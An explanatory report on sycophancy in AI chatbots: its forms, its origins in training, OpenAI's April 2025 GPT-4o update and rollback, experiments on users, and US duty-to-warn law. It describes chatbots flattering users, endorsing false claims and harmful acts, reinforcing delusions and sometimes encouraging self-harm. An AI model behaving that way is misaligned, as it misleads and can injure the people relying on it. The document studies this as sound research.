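# Do warnings work for sycophancy and other unintended chatbot behavior?

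## What is sycophancy, and how does it arise without anyone intending it?

Sycophancy is an AI chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter users when the facts do not warrant it. ChatGPT and similar products run on large language models, programs that compose replies using patterns learned from huge amounts of text. Researchers have found sycophancy in models from several companies, none of which intended it. Attorneys general, legislators and plaintiffs in the United States have since asked for warnings about it. Whether a warning can help depends a good deal on how the behavior looks to users and what causes it.

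In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot that he is putting his savings into a food truck. He wrongly says that trucks in his city need no permit, mentions that he has not told his wife, and pastes in a budget that leaves out insurance. The chatbot agrees that doing without a permit will save him money and calls not telling his wife an understandable way to spare her stress. It describes the budget as unusually thorough for a first-time owner and suggests names for the truck, but never mentions insurance.

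That one reply contains the main forms of sycophancy: agreement with a false claim, endorsement of the user's conduct, undeserved praise, and the omission of deserved criticism. The man could check the false claim by calling city hall, but he would have to know what a franker adviser would have written to recognize the rest.

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted sycophantic behaviors by whether the reply defers to the user's position (a claim or an opinion) or to the user as a person (their abilities or feelings), and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Most of the papers, 44 of the 70, covered open agreement with a checkable mistake, like the one about the permit. Only one covered replies that quietly hold the user to a lower standard without praising anyone.

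Ye and colleagues then asked 106 researchers, most of them academics, to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94 percent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, they agreed much less about what it is. Among behaviors directed at the user as a person, open ones such as unwarranted praise averaged 1.15, while implicit ones averaged 0.14, close to neutral. So the forms that are harder to detect are also the ones that specialists hesitate to call sycophancy. Tests also disagree because they treat different behaviors as sycophancy. SycEval, in which a simulated user disputes a correct answer, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model it covered, but ELEPHANT, which uses requests for personal advice, ranked Gemini the least. Someone who read a label saying "this product may be sycophantic" would have to guess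 which behavior it meant.

Agreement and sympathy are often right. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user has given a cue, such as a belief or a self-assessment; the reply moves toward that cue; and the move compromises accuracy, independent reasoning or correction. They check the third condition by asking whether a knowledgeable and honest adviser would have said something materially different. If the food truck budget had been complete, the same compliment would have been ordinary agreement. The wording would be identical in both cases, which is a large part of why users have trouble telling them apart.

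Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *ELEPHANT*. A user asked whether it was wrong to pretend to be broke and unemployed to a girlfriend of two years. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered that the user was not in the wrong and attributed the pretence to a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship. To test whether such verdicts reflect any moral view, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 accounts of personal conflicts and had a model retell each from the other party's side. The 11 models they tested cleared both parties in 48 percent of the pairs. Users see only the verdict on their own account, so they cannot make this comparison.

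### How training on approval rewards agreement

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from example requests paired with good answers. Many developers then train it on people's preferences. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model produces several answers to one prompt, and people mark which they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns from those marks to score answers. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

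Sycophancy can start with the human ratings used to train a chatbot. A rater who shares the user's mistake will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it, and a rater who recognizes the mistake may still prefer the kinder answer. If this happens often enough, the reward model learns to treat agreement as a sign of quality, and tuning the chatbot to score well on that model makes it more likely to agree with users.

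Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In the idealized case, tuning turns the original model's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x* into

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where *r* is the reward score, β is how hard the developer optimizes for it, and *Z* only makes the probabilities add up to one. Every answer gains or loses weight according to its score. Suppose the original model endorses a certain false belief 20 percent of the time and corrects it 80 percent of the time, and suppose the reward model scores every endorsement 1 and every correction 0. With β at 1, endorsements rise to about 40 percent. With β at 2 they reach about 65 percent. A modest tilt in the scores can therefore become a large change in behavior, although nobody along the way has asked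 for agreement. Under weak optimization the condition is simple: sycophancy grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correctness. They took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. When the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of several replies, choosing from a larger pool increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Since correct replies scored higher on most prompts, training on approval does not push toward flattery everywhere.

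Ye and colleagues surveyed experts, 88.7 percent of whom named preference training as the primary cause of sycophancy. Later evidence makes that look too confident. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that two sycophantic behaviors appear at different stages. Straight after pretraining, every model deferred to claims in the user's question. Abandoning a correct answer because the user objects was largely absent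 at that point, but appeared in every model with further training.

Human raters favor agreeable answers only mildly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings and compared how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. They chose the more agreeable answer more often, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and the gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The paper also found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models, and that automated graders can add to the pressure to agree if their instructions stress values such as supportiveness and empathy.

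These findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Shapira and colleagues describe a process that amplifies existing sycophancy, which pretraining and fine-tuning seem to supply. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that large models wrote much of the fine-tuning data they studied. Those models had already been through preference training, so human approval may have influenced the data indirectly. The three models they studied are also small, and commercial ones may differ. Even with these caveats, sycophancy arises as a by-product of several ordinary choices about data and scoring. Yang and colleagues also conclude that if sycophancy comes mainly from the early stages of training, the cause lies more in what developers choose to train on than in what users like, which matters for deciding who is responsible.

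### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an April update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI described in two published accounts. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI updated it every few months. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

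Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward flattery most when they judge answers to their own prompts, because they are the most likely to share the prompts' mistakes. Users who click the thumbs-up button are in this position when they rate replies to their own questions.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model's behavior looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version and the company compared their reactions with everyone else's. Safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The company also has experienced staff talk to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed those impressions against the favorable test results and released the update,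 a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By April 27, it could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, it limited the damage by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On April 28, it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took around 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the withdrawn update as "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A repost on the company's community forum, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), dates that account to April 29. The longer account followed on May 2.

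*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the update, known inside the company as HH, won the A/B test partly because people who had it were more likely to come back every day. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem before the release. The discrepancy bears on whether the company could have known about the problem, which matters under the law on the duty to warn.

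Users forced OpenAI to quickly withdraw HH, whose flattery was so blatant that people mocked it online, but a milder form of sycophancy remained for months. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which stayed the default until the less validating GPT-5 replaced it in August. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly described the last couple of updates, including the late March one, as too sycophantic. No one could have read a warning about HH before its release, either. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, did not announce it proactively, and admits that its release notes contained too little about the changes.

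### Other behaviors that nobody intended

An emergent behavioral risk is a risk from behavior that arises in training or long use without the developer intending it. Sycophancy is the best-studied example. Two others matter here because they are also hard for the user to see.

Chatbots can reinforce delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT told an accountant that he was living in a simulated reality, and told a corporate recruiter that he had discovered a formula that would break the internet. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. We can't tell from these counts how often the chatbot caused the crisis. But a user who is losing touch with reality is poorly placed to notice the problem, because the chatbot's confirmation seems to come from an outside source. OpenAI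 wasn't looking for such cases, because its investigators were searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations. The company later acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

The other is dependence, in which a person comes to rely on a chatbot for company or judgment in a way that harms them. OpenAI first studied its users' emotional attachment when it joined researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. A user whose habit grows a little each week has no obvious moment to ask whether it has become harmful.

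If a chatbot makes a plain factual error, such as giving the wrong date for a battle, the user can look it up, and so can anyone else who gets the same answer. The user could in principle check a sycophantic answer about facts too, but has little reason to, because it confirms what they already believed.

### Notices and design obligations

Governments can choose from several remedies, which public debate often confuses. An AI disclosure is a notice only that the user is talking to an AI. The man with the food truck already knew that, and the notice would contain nothing about his budget. A general warning is a standing notice, shown to everyone, that a product may behave in a harmful way. OpenAI's website has a minimal one, "ChatGPT can make mistakes," which mentions errors but not flattery. A targeted notice goes to a particular user about a response or conversation that a person or program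 has flagged. The company must be able to identify the bad replies to send one, and in April 2025 OpenAI had no release test that did this even for a whole model.

A design obligation is a legal duty to change how a product behaves, test it or withhold it, rather than a duty to inform. OpenAI in effect issued a voluntary recall when it went back to an older version of GPT-4o. A design obligation could make such a recall compulsory, or require companies to test for sycophancy before release.

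In December 2025, 42 American attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, to demand safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). The Iowa Attorney General's copy of the letter describes harm from "sycophantic and delusional" outputs both to vulnerable people and to people with no prior vulnerability, which would make it hard to confine a warning to an at-risk group. MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech* quotes the letter's demands for "clear and conspicuous" warnings for everyone and for companies to "promptly, clearly, and directly notify users" exposed to harmful outputs. The attorneys general hold that existing state law already requires the companies to warn users of risks and, separately, to avoid marketing defective products,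 according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of the letter, *40 state ags warn against delusional llm outputs* (2025).

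## Do users notice sycophancy, and does it harm them?

A warning about sycophancy is worth giving if the behavior harms people who would otherwise miss it. Experiments provide some evidence that users miss sycophancy and that it harms them, but the results depend a good deal on which chatbot the researchers used and what they compared it with.

### Advice about personal conflicts

The best-known evidence of harm is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). The study measured how often 11 models endorse things that users have done or plan to do. The prompts included 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a former supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong in a conflict. Readers had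 ruled against the poster in all 2,000. The models took the poster's side in 51 percent of these cases and endorsed the harmful acts 47 percent of the time. Overall, they affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

The 48 percent gap reported for requests for advice seems to be in percentage points, because people endorsed the action 39 percent of the time and the paper's chart plots each model's distance from that baseline. The rates for advice and harmful acts exclude the majority of replies, which took no explicit side. For the median model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice counted.

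Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit conflicts where readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers modified this chatbot to be either sycophantic or not, and steered people toward ambiguous, fairly low-stakes disputes, where they might change their minds. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

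On a seven-point scale, endorsement made participants feel more in the right by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the two imagined-conflict experiments and by 1.04 points, or about 25 percent, in the live chats. Their willingness to make amends, for example by apologizing or changing their behavior, fell by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined conflicts and by 0.49 points, or about 10 percent, in the live chats. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received endorsement.

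Participants also thought better of the chatbot that endorsed them. They rated its replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted it 6 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. They often called it "objective" or "fair", and endorsement influenced them more if they saw their adviser as objective. Making the tone warmer or more mechanical did not detectably change the chatbot's influence, and neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI. The effects held up when the researchers controlled for age, personality and attitudes to AI, so they do not seem limited to a few vulnerable people.

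These results are ratings and intentions recorded right after the conversation, and we don't know who later apologized. The comparison is a bigger problem because one group was told they had behaved well and the other that they had behaved badly. The difference between them may come as much from criticism making people contrite as from endorsement making them stubborn. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, though they report that readers often took neutral replies as approval.

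*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes a 1,099-person side experiment about conflicts that compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The experiment's questions differed from those in the *Science* study, but the result suggests that the disapproving chatbot accounts for some of the gap in that study.

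### Who notices

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested whether people can tell a sycophantic chatbot from a franker one. They recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes to repair a faulty machine learning program with one chatbot, and then repaired a different program with the other. A model that the students didn't see was given the planted errors, inferred what the student had misunderstood, and passed this on to whichever chatbot was in use. The sycophantic chatbot was instructed to agree, while the other had no such instructions and usually corrected the mistake.

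With the franker chatbot, students closed on average 49 percent of the gap between the faulty program's score and that of a fully repaired one. With the sycophantic chatbot they closed 5 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. When the interviewer asked whether the chatbots had differed, only 7 students described anything like sycophancy, while 5 mentioned something else, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and 12 had noticed no difference. The students did feel that they had improved the program more with the franker chatbot, but some attributed this to having worded their questions badly with the other one.

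Knowing about sycophancy in general doesn't seem to have helped the students much in recognizing it. When the interviewer raised the subject, 12 of them described real chatbots that contradict themselves to keep agreeing. Going by the participant numbers in the paper, only 4 of those 12 had recognized sycophancy in the experiment. A general warning would give users roughly the knowledge those students already had. With so few people, this is only weak evidence. The performance gap probably overstates what users would gain from a less sycophantic chatbot, because an ordinary chatbot isn't given a list of its user's misconceptions.

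In political conversations, people seem to judge a chatbot's bias by whether it shares their opinion. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with chatbots. According to a summary for the news site PsyPost, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), participants tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Talking to a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and they rated themselves further above average on desirable traits.

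One of these experiments separated facts from validation by having some chatbots supply facts about the topic while others only agreed or disagreed. The one-sided choice of facts caused most of the shift in attitudes, while most of the enjoyment came from validation. So a user watching for compliments would be paying attention to the part of the reply that has less effect on their attitudes.

Some users do catch it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, written in the second half of 2025. Users reported four main ways of detecting sycophancy:

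- They noticed stock praise, such as an opening line that calls every question excellent.
- They used what they already knew, for instance by submitting a business idea they knew to be bad.
- They put the same question to another chatbot, or checked a search engine or a book.
- They reworded a question and saw the answer change to suit them.

All of these methods except spotting stock praise take knowledge or effort. The man with the food truck could have tested his chatbot by pasting in a budget he knew was hopeless, but he would first have had to suspect that it was flattering him. We also can't estimate from the forum what share of users notice flattery, because the people who complain about it there have already noticed it.

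### Why a user who notices may welcome it

Noshin and colleagues used word lists to estimate how forum users felt about sycophancy and related behavior. About 10 percent of the discussion was positive and about 9.5 percent was negative. The method is crude, but the posts show why opinion is divided. Users who were isolated or recovering from trauma said they had come for the validation. One compared it to "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgment. Others had learned to skip past the compliments to the content.

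Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar preference when they let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. After a short conversation with each, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than other participants to say their choice gave the most useful advice, and people who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say theirs gave the most objective advice. A notice that a chatbot is not objective might not change many of these users' choice, since they weren't choosing it for objectivity.

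People can also rate a franker chatbot lower. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, a November 2026 study of everyday tasks, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one model. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two versions were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and an ordinary version had no special instructions. Two hundred people each discussed topics such as a four-day work week with one version. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version lower than the ordinary one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the chatbot expressed it.

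Neither sycophantic version scored higher than the ordinary one on any of these ratings. The ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80 percent of the time on standard tests, where a neutral model would score 50 percent.

### Ordinary chatbots and everyday decisions

Much of the evidence of harm comes from chatbots that researchers had instructed to agree. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) instead designed a chatbot to behave like ordinary ChatGPT and compared it with no chatbot. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included sharing $3 with a stranger, investing in a fund and working out a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to the chatbot for about three minutes, beginning with a message that mentioned their leaning.

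The ordinary version was measurably sycophantic, and 62 percent of the considerations it raised favored the user's leaning. Yet talking to it moved users away from their leanings on average. It lowered the choices of people inclined toward high answers by 0.11 standard deviations and raised the choices of those inclined toward low answers by 0.10, bringing the two groups 0.22 closer together (the figures are rounded). Without a chatbot, the groups were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the conversation closed roughly a fifth of the gap. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 percent expected the groups to move apart.

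The most likely explanation is that a sycophantic chatbot still passes on information. In tasks with a correct answer, the conversation improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The two groups also converged more when the chatbot stated more facts or gave a larger share of opposing arguments. Users may also discount flattery they have come to expect, which would fit the larger convergence among people who use AI at least weekly.

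More sycophancy still made the outcome worse. Conlon and Schwardmann told another version of the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning, which raised the share of considerations supporting that leaning to 77 percent. The convergence almost disappeared, though the groups did not end up further apart than they would have been without a chatbot. Participants also found this version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again.

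Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. All were sycophantic, but 73.5 percent were less so than the ordinary version in the experiment. Sycophancy has not trended upward since 2024.

This can be reconciled with the preference that Ibrahim and colleagues found, because their neutral chatbot was franker than a normal product. They had used a second model to strip out any validating language. Together, the studies suggest that people like a chatbot less when it agrees with them less than current products do, but don't like it more when it agrees more. If so, competition for users will not necessarily make sycophancy worse, but it gives companies little reason to reduce it.

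These reassuring results have limits. Three of the 30 tasks were yes-or-no choices, and when Conlon and Schwardmann measured how certain people were in those tasks instead of what they chose, the overall convergence fell from 0.22 to about 0.13. Many of the tasks have no right answer, so we can't say that people who moved toward the middle made better decisions. Sharing $3 with a stranger also puts much less of a person's self-image at stake than a quarrel with a sister. The moral tasks showed no less convergence than the others, but Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that politics and personal conflict may be different.

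Ordinary chatbots may not change people's political attitudes. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Rathje and colleagues found shifts only with chatbots instructed to agree or disagree, not with standard models. Naveed and Fain's results are consistent with this. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37 percent of discussions, with no detectable difference between the four chatbot versions. However, their confidence fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6 percent with the ordinary one. In a separate experiment, 198 people each used one of the versions for feedback on two complaint emails, and the finished emails were about equally good across versions. With only about 50 people per version, these experiments could easily have missed small effects.

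| Study | Chatbot | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Made to endorse the user | One that disapproved | More sure of being right, less willing to make amends |
| Bo and colleagues | Told to agree | One that corrected mistakes | Much worse debugging |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, side experiment | Told to agree | A neutral one | No added blame of the other person |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary, and told to agree | One told to put accuracy first | No detectable difference in opinion changes or writing quality |
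| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | No chatbot | Opposite-leaning people 0.22 standard deviations closer |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to be more sycophantic | No chatbot | No detectable change |

Researchers find the clearest harm when they compare a chatbot that agrees with users to one that criticizes or corrects them. None of these experiments shows that an ordinary chatbot leaves the average user worse off than no chatbot. The comparison with no chatbot is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot at all. The comparison with a franker chatbot is more useful for judging whether the maker should have built one, because a chatbot can be better than no advice and still be much worse than it could have been.

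### Weeks of use

A single conversation may also be the wrong thing to measure. In their main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was doing or considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do harm.

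The effects were small by the usual convention, which counts a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups (*d* = 0.2) as small. People who used the sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family, a shift of *d* = 0.19 relative to people who used the neutral one. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.20), but they did not spend less time with other people.

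Of the study's four primary outcomes, only the inclination to seek advice changed. The sycophantic chatbot did not make people less intellectually humble or change how well they felt other people understood them. It also didn't lead them to rate themselves further above the average person, unlike the political conversations that Rathje and colleagues studied.

The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so they can attribute these differences to sycophancy, which OpenAI and MIT could not do with their earlier survey of ChatGPT users. The researchers argue, reasonably, that even small effects matter across hundreds of millions of users, but three weeks is too short to tell whether the effects grow or level off. Ibrahim and colleagues' analysis suggests that satisfaction fell because the chatbot came close to making people feel as understood as their friends and family did. That can happen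 without any particular reply being wrong, so it is hard to see how a user would notice this kind of harm.

### Chat logs of delusional conversations

Such experiments can't study the most serious reported harms, so researchers have to start with people who may already have been harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came through a support group, and some had already appeared in news reports. One had died by suicide. The logs contained 391,562 messages, most of them from conversations with GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to label every message for 28 features and checked a sample by hand.

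The paper reports sycophancy in more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages in these logs in one passage, and more than 80 percent in another. In 37.5 percent of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One person, for example, was told that a remark was the kind of thing that becomes intellectual property worth billions. The sycophancy total also includes messages that merely summarize what the user has said, which made up 36 percent and which a good listener might also send. The automatic labels agreed with the majority of human raters 78 percent of the time.

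Recognizing that the chatbot was a machine did not always end a user's attachment to it. One participant wrote "you're just an AI" and in the same message promised not to turn away from it after one fight.

The logs provide limited evidence about cause because Moore and colleagues left out those without signs of delusion, so there is no group of unharmed users to compare with. We therefore don't know whether the chatbots flattered these 19 people more than they flatter other users. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation tended to continue more than twice as long as it did after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to turn romantic.

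The logs do show that users didn't invent the chatbots' behavior in these episodes. Chatbots endorsed implausible beliefs and, in about 10 percent of the cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, encouraged or facilitated self-harm. Researchers can't ethically assign people to a chatbot that they expect to reinforce a delusion. A more feasible next step would be to compare logs like these with those of equally heavy users who came to no harm. AI companies would have to share data that they currently keep private.

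## When must a maker warn, and does the duty reach a risk it did not foresee?

In a failure-to-warn claim, a plaintiff alleges that a product was unsafe because its maker didn't adequately warn of a risk it knew or should have known about. Each American state has its own law on these claims, but many courts draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary approved in 1997 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Henderson (1997), one of its drafters, describes it in *Restatement Third, Torts*. Courts don't have to follow it. Minnesota, for example, rejects its rule that plaintiffs must prove a feasible alternative to a bad design, as Steenson (1998) points out in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*.

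Under section 2(c), a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its "foreseeable risks of harm" and leaving them out made it "not reasonably safe". In practice a plaintiff generally has to show five things:

- The thing that did the harm is a product.
- The maker knew of the risk or could have discovered it.
- Ordinary users would not have recognized the danger.
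- The maker gave no warning, or an inadequate one.
- An adequate warning would have prevented the harm.

None of these rules depends on what the maker intended. Drug companies must warn about side effects they don't intend. So OpenAI could not defeat a claim by showing that nobody there wanted GPT-4o to flatter people, though it might if it showed that nobody could have known about the risk.

Product liability also depends on the type of harm. Section 1 of the Restatement covers "harm to persons or property" (quoted in an NYU Law (2014) course outline). If the man with the food truck loses his savings, his loss is purely financial, and such losses generally fall under contract and consumer protection law instead. A person who feels more in the right after a quarrel has an even weaker claim. Most of the effects researchers have measured in experiments therefore fall outside product liability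 law. The lawsuits mainly concern deaths and psychiatric crises, where the evidence about cause is weakest.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability, under which a plaintiff need not prove that the maker was careless, applies only to products. In *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered whether a chatbot app is a product. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. She sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case, partly by arguing that the app was a service.

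Conway noted that courts generally don't treat words, images or ideas as products. One court had refused to treat a video game as a product when it had allegedly inspired a stabbing. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product when a plaintiff claimed that it had distracted a driver. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of design choices were the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the inability to exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms.

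Sycophancy is hard to place on either side of that line. A flattering reply is made of words, and a jury would have to read them to decide whether they did harm. But the tendency to flatter results from training choices and appears across unrelated topics, and researchers can measure how often it occurs, as engineers measure how often a part fails. The closest item on Conway's list is the human mannerisms, which also consist of text. Under her reasoning, a plaintiff would do better to attack the tendency than the specific opinion the chatbot endorsed.

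OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service. This was still a central question in the main group of lawsuits against the company on December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If OpenAI wins on this point, plaintiffs could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care.

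### Unintended and unknowable risks

Courts once disagreed about whether a maker could be liable for failing to warn of a risk that nobody could have known about. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers with asbestos-related diseases sued manufacturers, who replied that the danger was not yet known to science when they sold the asbestos. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that this was no defense to strict liability. It reasoned that manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries through their prices, that liability for undiscovered hazards encourages safety research, and that trials about what scientists could have known decades earlier confuse juries.

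The obvious objection is that nobody can warn of an unknowable danger, so a company that has to pay for the harm is in effect insuring its customers. Two years later, the same court decided *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, brought by Carol Ann Feldman, whose teeth had turned gray after she took an antibiotic as a small child. The court limited *Beshada* to its circumstances and held that a drug maker has to warn only of risks it knew or should have known about. But it expected the maker to know what an expert in the field would know, and required the maker to prove that the information had not been available.

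*Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991) matters more for OpenAI, because most of the private suits against it are in California. The California Supreme Court held that a maker is strictly liable for failing to warn only if the warning concerned "a particular risk that was known or knowable" by the best scientific knowledge available when it distributed the product. That limit helps defendants, but the court also kept strict liability separate from negligence, so a maker that knew of a substantial risk can't escape a strict liability claim by arguing that a sensible company would have thought it too unlikely to mention.

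In *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare* (1998), a case about silicone breast implants, Massachusetts stopped judging warnings with hindsight, which few other states still did. Since then, a maker there has not been liable for failing to warn of risks that it could neither reasonably foresee nor discover by reasonable testing before sale. Florence Vassallo still won, because the jury had also found the company negligent.

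Little remains of *Beshada*'s rule, so in most states a maker can still argue that a risk was unknowable. That defense is narrow for a chatbot developer, because it doesn't cover risks that reasonable testing would have revealed. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, although outside researchers had already published ways to measure it. *Beshada*'s argument about research is also stronger for chatbots than for asbestos, since the developer decides which tests to run and holds the records of how people use the product. Under *Feldman*'s rule, OpenAI would have to prove that it could not have known of a risk, whereas in California the plaintiff has to prove that it could have, mostly with documents that OpenAI controls.

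It is harder to say how specific a maker's knowledge must be. Every developer knows that training can produce unintended habits, but not which ones will appear. *Anderson*'s phrase "a particular risk" suggests that this general knowledge is not enough to create a duty to warn. A warning that a model "may behave in unexpected ways" also wouldn't help users much, because it gives them nothing to watch for.

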